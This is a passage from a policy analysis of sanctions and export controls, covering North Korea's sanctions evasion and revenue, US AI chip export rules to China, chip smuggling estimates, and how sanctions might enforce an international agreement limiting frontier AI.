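North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, stopped nuclear and ICBM tests after November 2017 and met President Trump in Singapore the following June. Before their second summit, William Brown, an analyst writing for the Korea Economic Institute, argued from China's trade figures that Kim would probably not arrive in the stronger bargaining position. The two leaders met in Hanoi in February 2019 and left without an agreement.

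Trump said Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told reporters that night that his country had asked for relief only from the parts of five UN resolutions, passed in 2016 and 2017, that hurt the civilian economy. In return, it had offered to dismantle the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon in front of American experts. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because those five resolutions contained nearly all the UN sanctions on ordinary trade.

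Kim did not ask for an end to the arms embargo or the ban on nuclear and missile goods. He may have known he could not get it, but his request is still good evidence that the lost exports hurt. It also shows how much he would give up to get them back. He would have kept his warheads, his missiles and any enrichment plants outside Yongbyon, where American officials believed he had at least one. They also objected that the relief would be worth billions of dollars, which he could spend on more weapons. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that Trump suggested a percentage reduction in sanctions instead and that Kim did not take up the idea. If so, Kim was not desperate for whatever relief he could get.

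### Ships and workers

North Korea evades the ban on coal and the cap on fuel with ship-to-ship transfers like those that carry Iranian oil to China. UN experts estimated that North Korea exported 3.7 million tons of coal in the first eight months of 2019 and moved most of it to Chinese barges at sea. They valued the coal at about $370 million, more than North Korea's recorded exports for the whole year. Their report also included a US estimate that tankers had delivered up to 3.9 million barrels of refined oil by the end of October, nearly eight times the annual cap. The United States assumed that the tankers were almost full, and Russia and China disputed the estimate.

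The best recent figures on workers come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan. Its report *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that overseas labor earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, although the UN Security Council had ordered countries to send all such workers home by the end of 2019.

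China hosts an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of these workers and Russia another 15,000 to 30,000. Some of those in Russia hold student visas, and some build military drones. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. The ranges are wide because much of the evidence comes from the member governments' intelligence, and neither host country has an interest in giving better numbers.

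IT workers earn far more per person. They use stolen or purchased identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cites typical earnings of $3,500 to $10,000 a month. At that rate, the 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers that the MSMT reported in China would bring in $42 million to $180 million a year.

Host governments can hinder this work when they want to. In April 2025 China reportedly arrested a North Korean IT worker for stealing Chinese military secrets, and it has since watched the others more closely, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). New teams had trouble entering China, so one North Korean company rented a building in Sinuiju, on the North Korean side of the border, where its staff could use the Chinese internet.

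### Stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea now earns more from theft than from labor. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that it stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 money came from a single theft in February, when North Korean hackers took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit (the FBI estimates $1.5 billion). Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) cites an American estimate of more than $2 billion for all of 2025.

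The hackers pass the cryptocurrency through several online services to hide its origin, then sell it for ordinary money, often to private traders in China. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and IT work. An American government editorial published by VOA reports that North Korea has converted everything it took from Bybit. The middlemen keep a share, so the government receives less than the total value of the reported thefts. It can also spend some of the cryptocurrency directly. Officials have used stablecoins, which hold a fixed value against the dollar, in deals for military equipment and copper.

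Thefts and labor together brought in roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025, before middlemen took their share. That is close to the country's recorded exports in 2016, before the heaviest sanctions. Revenue in 2025 was unusually high because one theft produced about half the total. But the money reaches the weapons program more directly than coal revenue did, because nearly all the hackers and IT workers answer to organizations that the UN has listed for their part in the nuclear and missile programs.

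### What the weapons cost

Nobody outside North Korea knows what its weapons cost. In 2022 a South Korean government defense institute estimated that the country had spent between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion on its nuclear program since the 1970s. It also estimated that the 33 ballistic missiles North Korea launched in the first half of that year cost $400 million to $650 million. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a disarmament group, estimated North Korea's nuclear spending in 2023 at $856 million, but based that figure on a rough guess at the country's military budget.

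These figures could easily be off by half. Even if the true cost were twice the campaign's estimate, North Korea's illicit income in 2025 would have covered it. That income must also pay for fuel, machinery and the comforts of the elite, so not all of it goes to weapons. But lack of money is unlikely to stop the program while thefts continue on this scale.

### China and Russia

China has reason to dislike North Korea's bomb, which gives the United States grounds to keep forces and missile defenses nearby, but it has stronger reasons to fear North Korea's collapse. Refugees would cross into China, somebody would have to secure the warheads, and a united Korea might be an American ally. China was therefore willing to support sanctions that hurt Kim's government but not ones that might bring it down, which explains the generous cap on crude oil.

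Those priorities have become clearer. On 1 December 2026, President Xi Jinping told Kim in Beijing that China's firm support for him would remain "unchanged" and called for more cross-border infrastructure and trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) noted that neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear program.

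Russia changed more abruptly. Its army ran short of ammunition after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and by the autumn of 2023 Russia was receiving large arms shipments from North Korea. The MSMT's first report, in May 2025, counted up to nine million artillery shells and rockets delivered in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles by then. North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers in 2024. In return, Russia supplied air defense equipment and, in 2024, over a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the annual cap. All of these weapons deliveries broke an embargo that Russia had voted for.

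Russia and China have also used their vetoes in the Security Council. Resolution 2397 committed the Council to tighten the oil caps if North Korea tested another ICBM. North Korea resumed ICBM tests in 2022, but that May both countries vetoed an American proposal to tighten the caps. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts, which had investigated violations since 2009 and had begun to report on Russia's purchases of North Korean arms. Thirteen members voted for the extension and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

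Eleven governments set up the MSMT that October to replace it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The team can publish what its members know, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China do not take part. In September 2026, North Korea dismissed it as an American-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them. Russia could end the panel only because the panel's mandate needed renewing every year. As with Iran, the legal ban has outlasted the great-power agreement that made it effective.

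### A growing arsenal

South Korea's defense minister told lawmakers in August 2026 that North Korea was generally believed to have 80 to 120 warheads. The day before, Trump had put the number at 57 (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026). Estimates may differ partly because some are counts of assembled weapons and others are counts of the weapons North Korea could make with its nuclear material. By every estimate, the arsenal is growing. In December, satellite images showed a large new building going up beside the main reactor at Yongbyon, shortly after Kim called for more nuclear material (Zwirko, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, 2026).

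On 31 October 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry called sanctions "futile" and said they would never affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state. It was answering a joint statement in which eleven countries and the European Union promised to keep monitoring violations, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea would not have made the removal of sanctions its main demand in Hanoi if it thought them harmless, but it is right that they have not made it give up any warheads.

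### Why the sanctions failed

UN sanctions came too late to deter North Korea from building a nuclear weapon. The Security Council imposed the first ones after the country's first nuclear test, so from the start it was trying to take away a weapon that already existed. The sanctions that seriously hurt North Korea's economy followed its fifth test.

The United States also had little to take away from North Korea. In Miller's theory, the threat of American sanctions works on states that depend on the United States, and North Korea had been under an American embargo since 1950. Starting a bomb program therefore lost it little trade, and giving the program up would not by itself have brought normal trade. Only China could impose a large economic loss, and it did not want to risk the consequences.

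Kim's government can also shift the burden of sanctions onto other people. It does not face voters like those who elected Rouhani in Iran, and it can take most of a worker's wages to make up for lost exports. The economist Yong Suk Lee compared satellite images of North Korea at night and found that when sanctions increased, its cities grew brighter relative to the countryside. This suggests that the government protected the places it valued most. Night lights are a crude measure of income, but almost no better data exist.

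Above all, Kim regards the weapons as a guarantee that nobody will overthrow him, and Gaddafi's fate in Libya can only have strengthened that belief. North Korea wrote its nuclear status into its constitution in 2023 (Gómez 2026, *Why North Korea Rejects Denuclearisation*). If its leaders think the bomb keeps them alive, B in the decision rule is larger than almost any economic loss a sender could impose.

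### Too late and too leaky?

Supporters of sanctions reply that nobody has tried them properly. China enforced them strictly for perhaps a year and a half, and by 2019 coal was leaving North Korea by barge and recorded trade was recovering. They argue that Kim might have offered far more than Yongbyon if the Security Council had banned North Korean coal exports in 2006 and China had kept up the pressure.

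The pandemic provided a rough test of this argument. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020, and its recorded trade that year fell to about 15 percent of the 2017 level. Kim made no nuclear concessions, and in 2022 he launched more missiles than in any earlier year. The comparison with sanctions is imperfect because he could reopen the border whenever he liked, and no foreign government was offering to end the hardship in exchange for his weapons. Still, it shows that the government could survive a larger economic shock than sanctions had ever caused.

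It is more plausible that sanctions slowed the program. North Korea mines its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges, so sanctions probably had only a modest effect on its bomb material. Its missiles depend more on imports. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv, Ukraine, in January 2024. About three-quarters of the components came from companies based in the United States. North Korea had to buy them all through intermediaries, which must have added delay and expense, but it still obtained them, and many were less than three years old.

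The size of North Korea's arsenal also does not show whether UN sanctions limited it. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, nearly three times as many as North Korea. But Pakistan began its program earlier, has a much larger economy and received Chinese help, which could explain the difference even if UN sanctions had no effect.

Russian trade may now be undoing whatever delay the sanctions achieved, and it has made sanctions relief less valuable to Kim than it was at the 2019 Hanoi summit. Deccan Chronicle's *Kim-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that his ties with Russia have given him more leverage with the United States and China. On 4 December 2026 Trump said he would meet Kim "pretty soon", according to The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026). If they meet, Kim will have several times as many warheads as he had in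 2019, and Russia and China will both be willing to trade with him.

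## Export controls on AI chips as a first test

North Korea needs little foreign help to make bomb material, but no country, including the United States, can yet make the most advanced AI chips alone. Since October 2022 the American government has used China's dependence on foreign suppliers to restrict its access to these chips. The export controls are the first large attempt to deny a state the means of building frontier AI, although their purpose has been to slow a rival rather than to enforce an agreement.

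### What frontier AI needs

Training a frontier AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, because developers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a huge body of data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40 percent of that. A 2023 American executive order made companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One H100 would need almost 8,000 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand H100s could finish it in a month and would have cost about $3 billion in 2025. Developers need still more chips to run the finished system for its users.

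Chips are easier to withhold than the other inputs to frontier AI. Algorithms spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, and China has plenty of electricity. Chips are physical goods, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can track them because they are expensive and specialized, and because frontier AI takes thousands of them.

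Very few firms can make AI chips. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and sends the plans to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, then packages the chip with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle.

| Step | Main firms | Market share |
|---|---|---|
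| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Nvidia had well over half the market in 2025 |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all of it; SK Hynix had over half in 2025 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All of it |

Nvidia's lead in chip design is the least secure of these positions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, equivalent in computing power to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s and double the previous quarter's shipments.

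All these firms are based in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. The United States also claims legal authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which TSMC and its competitors all use. It can therefore stop a sale from Taiwan by requiring a licence.

### From the first rule to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its best chips that had slower links and so fell outside the rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by no longer considering link speed.

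BIS scores a chip's processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main limit in 2023 was 4,800, and the H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of about 2,400. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

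In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving the best chips and models to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

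President Trump blocked the H20 that spring and allowed it again in the summer. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he said China could buy the H200. The H200 matches the H100's processing power, which is more than six times the H20's, and has better memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS would consider licences for chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the old limit. A seller could ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

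The US government's goal has become more modest. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The January 2026 rule is meant only to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest of all the rules to enforcing common standards, because it made access to chips depend on the buyer's conduct.

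None of the rules specified what China could do to have the controls lifted. That suits a policy of denying China chips, because the United States wants to keep its lead whatever China's leaders decide. A government enforcing an AI agreement would instead have to offer chips to a state that complied. A six-month delay may be valuable to a competitor in a race, but an agreement fails if a state outside it builds the forbidden system, even six months late.

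### The rules in late 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile found a legal way around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. Together with the January rule, it leaves the following requirements:

| Who wants the chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| A buyer in China, for chips up to about the H200's level | Licence, decided case by case |
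| A buyer in China, for more powerful chips | Licence, normally refused |
| A Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence, normally refused |
| A data center anywhere that supplies a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |
| A buyer in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American |

BIS had confirmed the rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad in guidance of 31 May, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for data centers as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule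 exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

BIS added the five countries because it considers them likely routes for smuggling. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could themselves face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, a threat much like secondary sanctions. Other governments have gained easier access. In July, BIS (2026) let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there buy advanced chips without a licence.

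### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though some sellers may have exaggerated or listed the same goods twice. After combining this with press reports, CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median estimate of 140,000.

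Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which pointed to almost 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one H100's peak processing speed. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

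Trade records offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries record goods in transit. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a separate estimate, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That is enough power to run and cool about a million H100s, a number within Epoch AI's range but well above its median.

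These estimates also roughly indicate China's share of the world's computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies a world total of around 20 million, so China had about a tenth. Across the range of smuggling estimates, its share runs from about 8 to 14 percent. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

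### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the company aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. An American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. The better version, the 910C, roughly matches the H100, which was three years old by then. Even if Huawei met its target and every chip equaled an H100, its output for the year would be a fifth of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

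The lower quality of Chinese-made chips further reduces their value. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so its manufacturers print advanced circuits in more steps with older equipment, which ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Epoch AI says large training runs are harder, though not impossible, because the chips have defects and many developers share the supply.

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, ranked first on one independent index in early December among models whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November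 and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in performance, Bloomberg reported, but the best American models still appear to be some months ahead.

A gap of months between Chinese and American models is surprisingly small, given that China has a tenth of the world's computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the whole world had as much computing power more than two years ago as China has now. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference with efficient training methods, rented chips and what they can learn from American models. They may lag further behind in how many users they can serve, which model rankings do not measure.

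### Do the controls hold China back?

Supporters say the controls work but need time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that chips go out of date so quickly that a country cut off from new ones cannot stay competitive. The Washington think tank IFP opposed the sale of a newer Nvidia chip, the B30A, because it would give Chinese laboratories supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. There is also evidence from China. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

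Some of the supporters' claims now look doubtful. In 2024 Belfield judged smuggling to be small and insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. His expectation that China would need many years to build its own supply chain looks more accurate, since Huawei's chips are still several years behind.

Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of the controls. He told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had earlier called the controls a failure that spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from sales to China, but he may still be right. South Africa's arms industry grew under an embargo, and Chinese companies that once preferred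 Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei.

But the Chinese government was subsidizing chipmakers years before 2022, and while the controls have raised demand for Chinese chips, they also limit production by withholding the machines and memory that chipmakers need. Selling American chips again has not reversed the policy of self-reliance either. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the Chinese government was letting in only a limited number of H200s and that domestic chips had already taken over the market.

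Another objection is that better algorithms can replace chips. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, competed with leading American models although its training took only about 4 × 10^24 operations, according to Scher and colleagues, so a restricted developer can get surprisingly far. But DeepSeek trained its models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 export limits, so its success was partly due to a badly written rule. American developers can also copy an efficient method and use it on many more chips.

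The third objection, that the sender's commercial interests undermine the controls, has the strongest evidence behind it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 from December 2025 to May 2026. The approved total exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. If sellers had delivered all the approved chips, China's computing power would have grown by more than two-fifths.

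About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former official Chris McGuire questions whether the Commerce Department did any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The department replied that the January rule added significant security requirements.

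Trade diplomacy has weakened the controls too. In November 2025, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies, as part of a trade truce with China. The United States made these concessions in return for sales and calmer trade relations, whereas it gave Pakistan waivers in the 1980s in return for help in a war.

Most of the approved chips seem not to have reached Chinese data centers, and the Chinese government was largely responsible. Kessler told Congress in July that very few had shipped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said it sold China $2.4 billion worth of such chips in the quarter to 25 October.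 At usual prices that would buy fewer than 100,000, so either most of the chips in Hong Kong were sold earlier or the reported figure is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the approved chips to China.

The controls have therefore clearly limited China's computing power, but they have limited its AI models less. Nobody can say how large the gap would be if the United States had enforced one consistent policy since 2022. In the last year, the United States was ready to sell chips and China was reluctant to buy them, so the period is a poor test of what denying China chips would do.

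### Chips for Russia

Russia is another test of how much gets past export controls. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted chip sales to it. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia still imported about $8.8 billion of the goods its weapons most depend on, including chips, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Much of the supply came through China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States has repeatedly blacklisted the middlemen. *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one round that blacklisted 14 entities in Türkiye and others in India, Malaysia and Singapore, partly for diverting American goods to Russia.

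Most of these are ordinary chips, which many firms make by the billion. A missile needs only a few dozen, so a smuggler can carry a weapons factory's supply in a suitcase. AI chips are easier to control, but some have still reached Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia 1,111 servers of a model that holds eight top AI chips, which would be almost 9,000 chips in total. That is a serious failure of the controls, but it is less than a tenth of the hundred thousand H100s in the earlier example, and Russia has produced no frontier model.

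### Chips and centrifuges compared

| | AI chips | Enrichment equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One to three firms at many steps | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each listed dual-use item |
| Civilian demand | Huge, and from nearly every industry | Small for centrifuges, larger for pumps and valves |
| Detection | Large data centers are conspicuous, scattered ones are not | Plants can be small, but uranium leaves traces |
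| Useful life of a stock | A few years at the frontier | Centrifuges last for years, enriched uranium indefinitely |

The numbers of suppliers, which come from Belfield, are the best reason to expect chip controls to work better than nuclear ones. South Africa could replace American reactor fuel with European fuel, but a country that loses access to TSMC and ASML has no comparable alternative.

Civilian demand makes the controls harder to enforce and more expensive. Few honest customers want thousands of centrifuges, so a large order is suspicious. Banks, hospitals and film studios have good reasons to buy or rent AI chips, and every refusal costs an American company a sale. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Belfield points out that the controls still leave nearly all electronics unaffected, because fewer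 than one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips.

A single data center for the largest training runs may soon use as much electricity as a city of a million people, which is hard to hide, but a government that wanted secrecy could spread its chips over many smaller, linked sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Chips that have been moved leave behind nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors can swab from a building years after enrichment has stopped.

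Old chips lose their value only in comparison with new ones. China's stock of H100s falls behind each year because American companies keep buying better chips, so a sender that wants to stay ahead can mostly wait. If an AI agreement stopped progress at a fixed level, the same H100s would remain useful until they wore out. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that about a thousand H100s could exceed in a month.

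## Could sanctions deter a state from building frontier AI?

A state that already owns a thousand H100s could break that limit without importing more chips, so an AI agreement could not rely on export controls alone. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence on how sanctions might enforce one comes from written proposals, the nuclear record and a few recent episodes.

### What the proposals ask sanctions to do

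Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Members could buy AI chips from one another under supervision, but they would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a state outside the agreement. They would also need the coalition's approval to sell such a state any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A state could therefore lose much of its electronics trade for staying outside the agreement, even if no one had accused it of building frontier AI.

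If a member broke the limits, the Council could order closer monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. Governments would normally respond to any state building a prohibited system, member or not, first with trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would turn to sabotage or force only if those failed or there was no time for them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

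*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead to make restrictions an ordinary condition of trade. An international organization would certify countries whose regulators enforce agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and refuse to export AI chips to them. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments normally hope that others will bear the cost of enforcement, but under this plan a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified country would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues warn that the arrangement could break down if one or two large markets left. It also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict a military project.

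Belfield proposes a narrower Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear equipment to states without safeguards. Members would stop selling large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet international safety standards, and could resume sales once it complied. He expects the United States and its allies to start the agreement without China.

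Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects much less from penalties. He asks when such limits should end, in a scenario where China and the NATO countries have signed an agreement and none of them can switch off another's chips. He assumes, without testing it, that material penalties would then constrain the great powers only slightly and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it may not be pessimistic enough, because concern for reputation did not stop China from selling missile technology after promising restraint, Russia from buying North Korean shells under an embargo it had voted for, or the United States from leaving the Iran deal.

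### Sanctions against the clock

The decision rule treats the cost of sanctions, S, as a single sum. With AI the timing matters too, because sanctions cost the target little until they begin to bite, and the project may finish first. The loss before completion is

Y × r × (T − D)

where Y is the target's annual output, r the share of it lost each year once sanctions bite, T the length of the project in years, and D the delay before they bite. If D is as long as T or longer, the loss is zero.

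This example uses invented numbers. A country with an output of $500 billion a year starts a 24-month project. Sanctions take 18 months to have an effect, then cost the country 5 percent of its output, or $25 billion, a year. The project ends six months later, by which time the country has lost $12.5 billion. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Loss before completion |
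|---|---|
| None | $12.5 billion |
| Output of $1 trillion | $25 billion |
| Loss of 10 percent a year | $25 billion |
| Delay of 6 months | $37.5 billion |
| Project of 36 months | $37.5 billion |
| Project of 18 months or less | Nothing |

Making the sanctions twice as severe doubles the loss, but making them start to hurt a year earlier triples it. A chip ban that lengthens the project by a year also triples the loss. Denying a state inputs such as chips can therefore strengthen deterrence even when it cannot stop a project.

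Even $37.5 billion may not be much of a deterrent. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. A government might also value the technology for military reasons.

T could become short, judging by Finke's figures. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve months. In the example, either data center would be finished before the sanctions began to hurt. With Iran, six years passed between the Security Council's first demand and the full European oil embargo.

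This contrast makes sanctions look somewhat slower than they need to be. Finke's construction times assume that the builder can get the chips, but a state outside the agreement might spend years collecting them. Senders can also act much faster than they did against Iran. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Banco Delta Asia when the US Treasury named it. Most of the delay over Iran arose because governments had to agree on each step. An AI agreement that fixed the penalties in advance, as Trager and colleagues want, could remove much of that delay, though a trade ban would still take time to weaken an economy.

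Advance warning would help too. The twelve months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose would give the remaining members time to prepare sanctions against a departing state. Finke recommends only four months, because members might need to leave quickly if an outsider was catching up with them.

A penalty built into the chips would take effect almost immediately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests chips that need a revocable licence to run, or that shut down after exceeding a limit on computation. Existing chips cannot do this securely. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government.

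Leaders also have to consider sanctions that continue after the project is finished. Another five years of them would cost the country in the example $125 billion. But suppose its leaders expect the new system to make them so powerful that other governments will have to deal with them, and see only a one-in-five chance that the sanctions will last. The expected later cost then falls to $25 billion, for a total of $37.5 billion.

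The nuclear record is mixed on how long sanctions last. American sanctions over the Indian and Pakistani tests ended after about three years, while the UN's sanctions on North Korea have lasted twenty. A decisive lead in AI might give a state far more bargaining power than a few bombs would, but nobody knows whether such a lead is possible or how long it would last.

### A middle power that imports its chips

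A country that imports its chips is the easiest of the likely targets. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. The United States could block chip sales with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and it could also cut off the target's access to American data centers and AI models.

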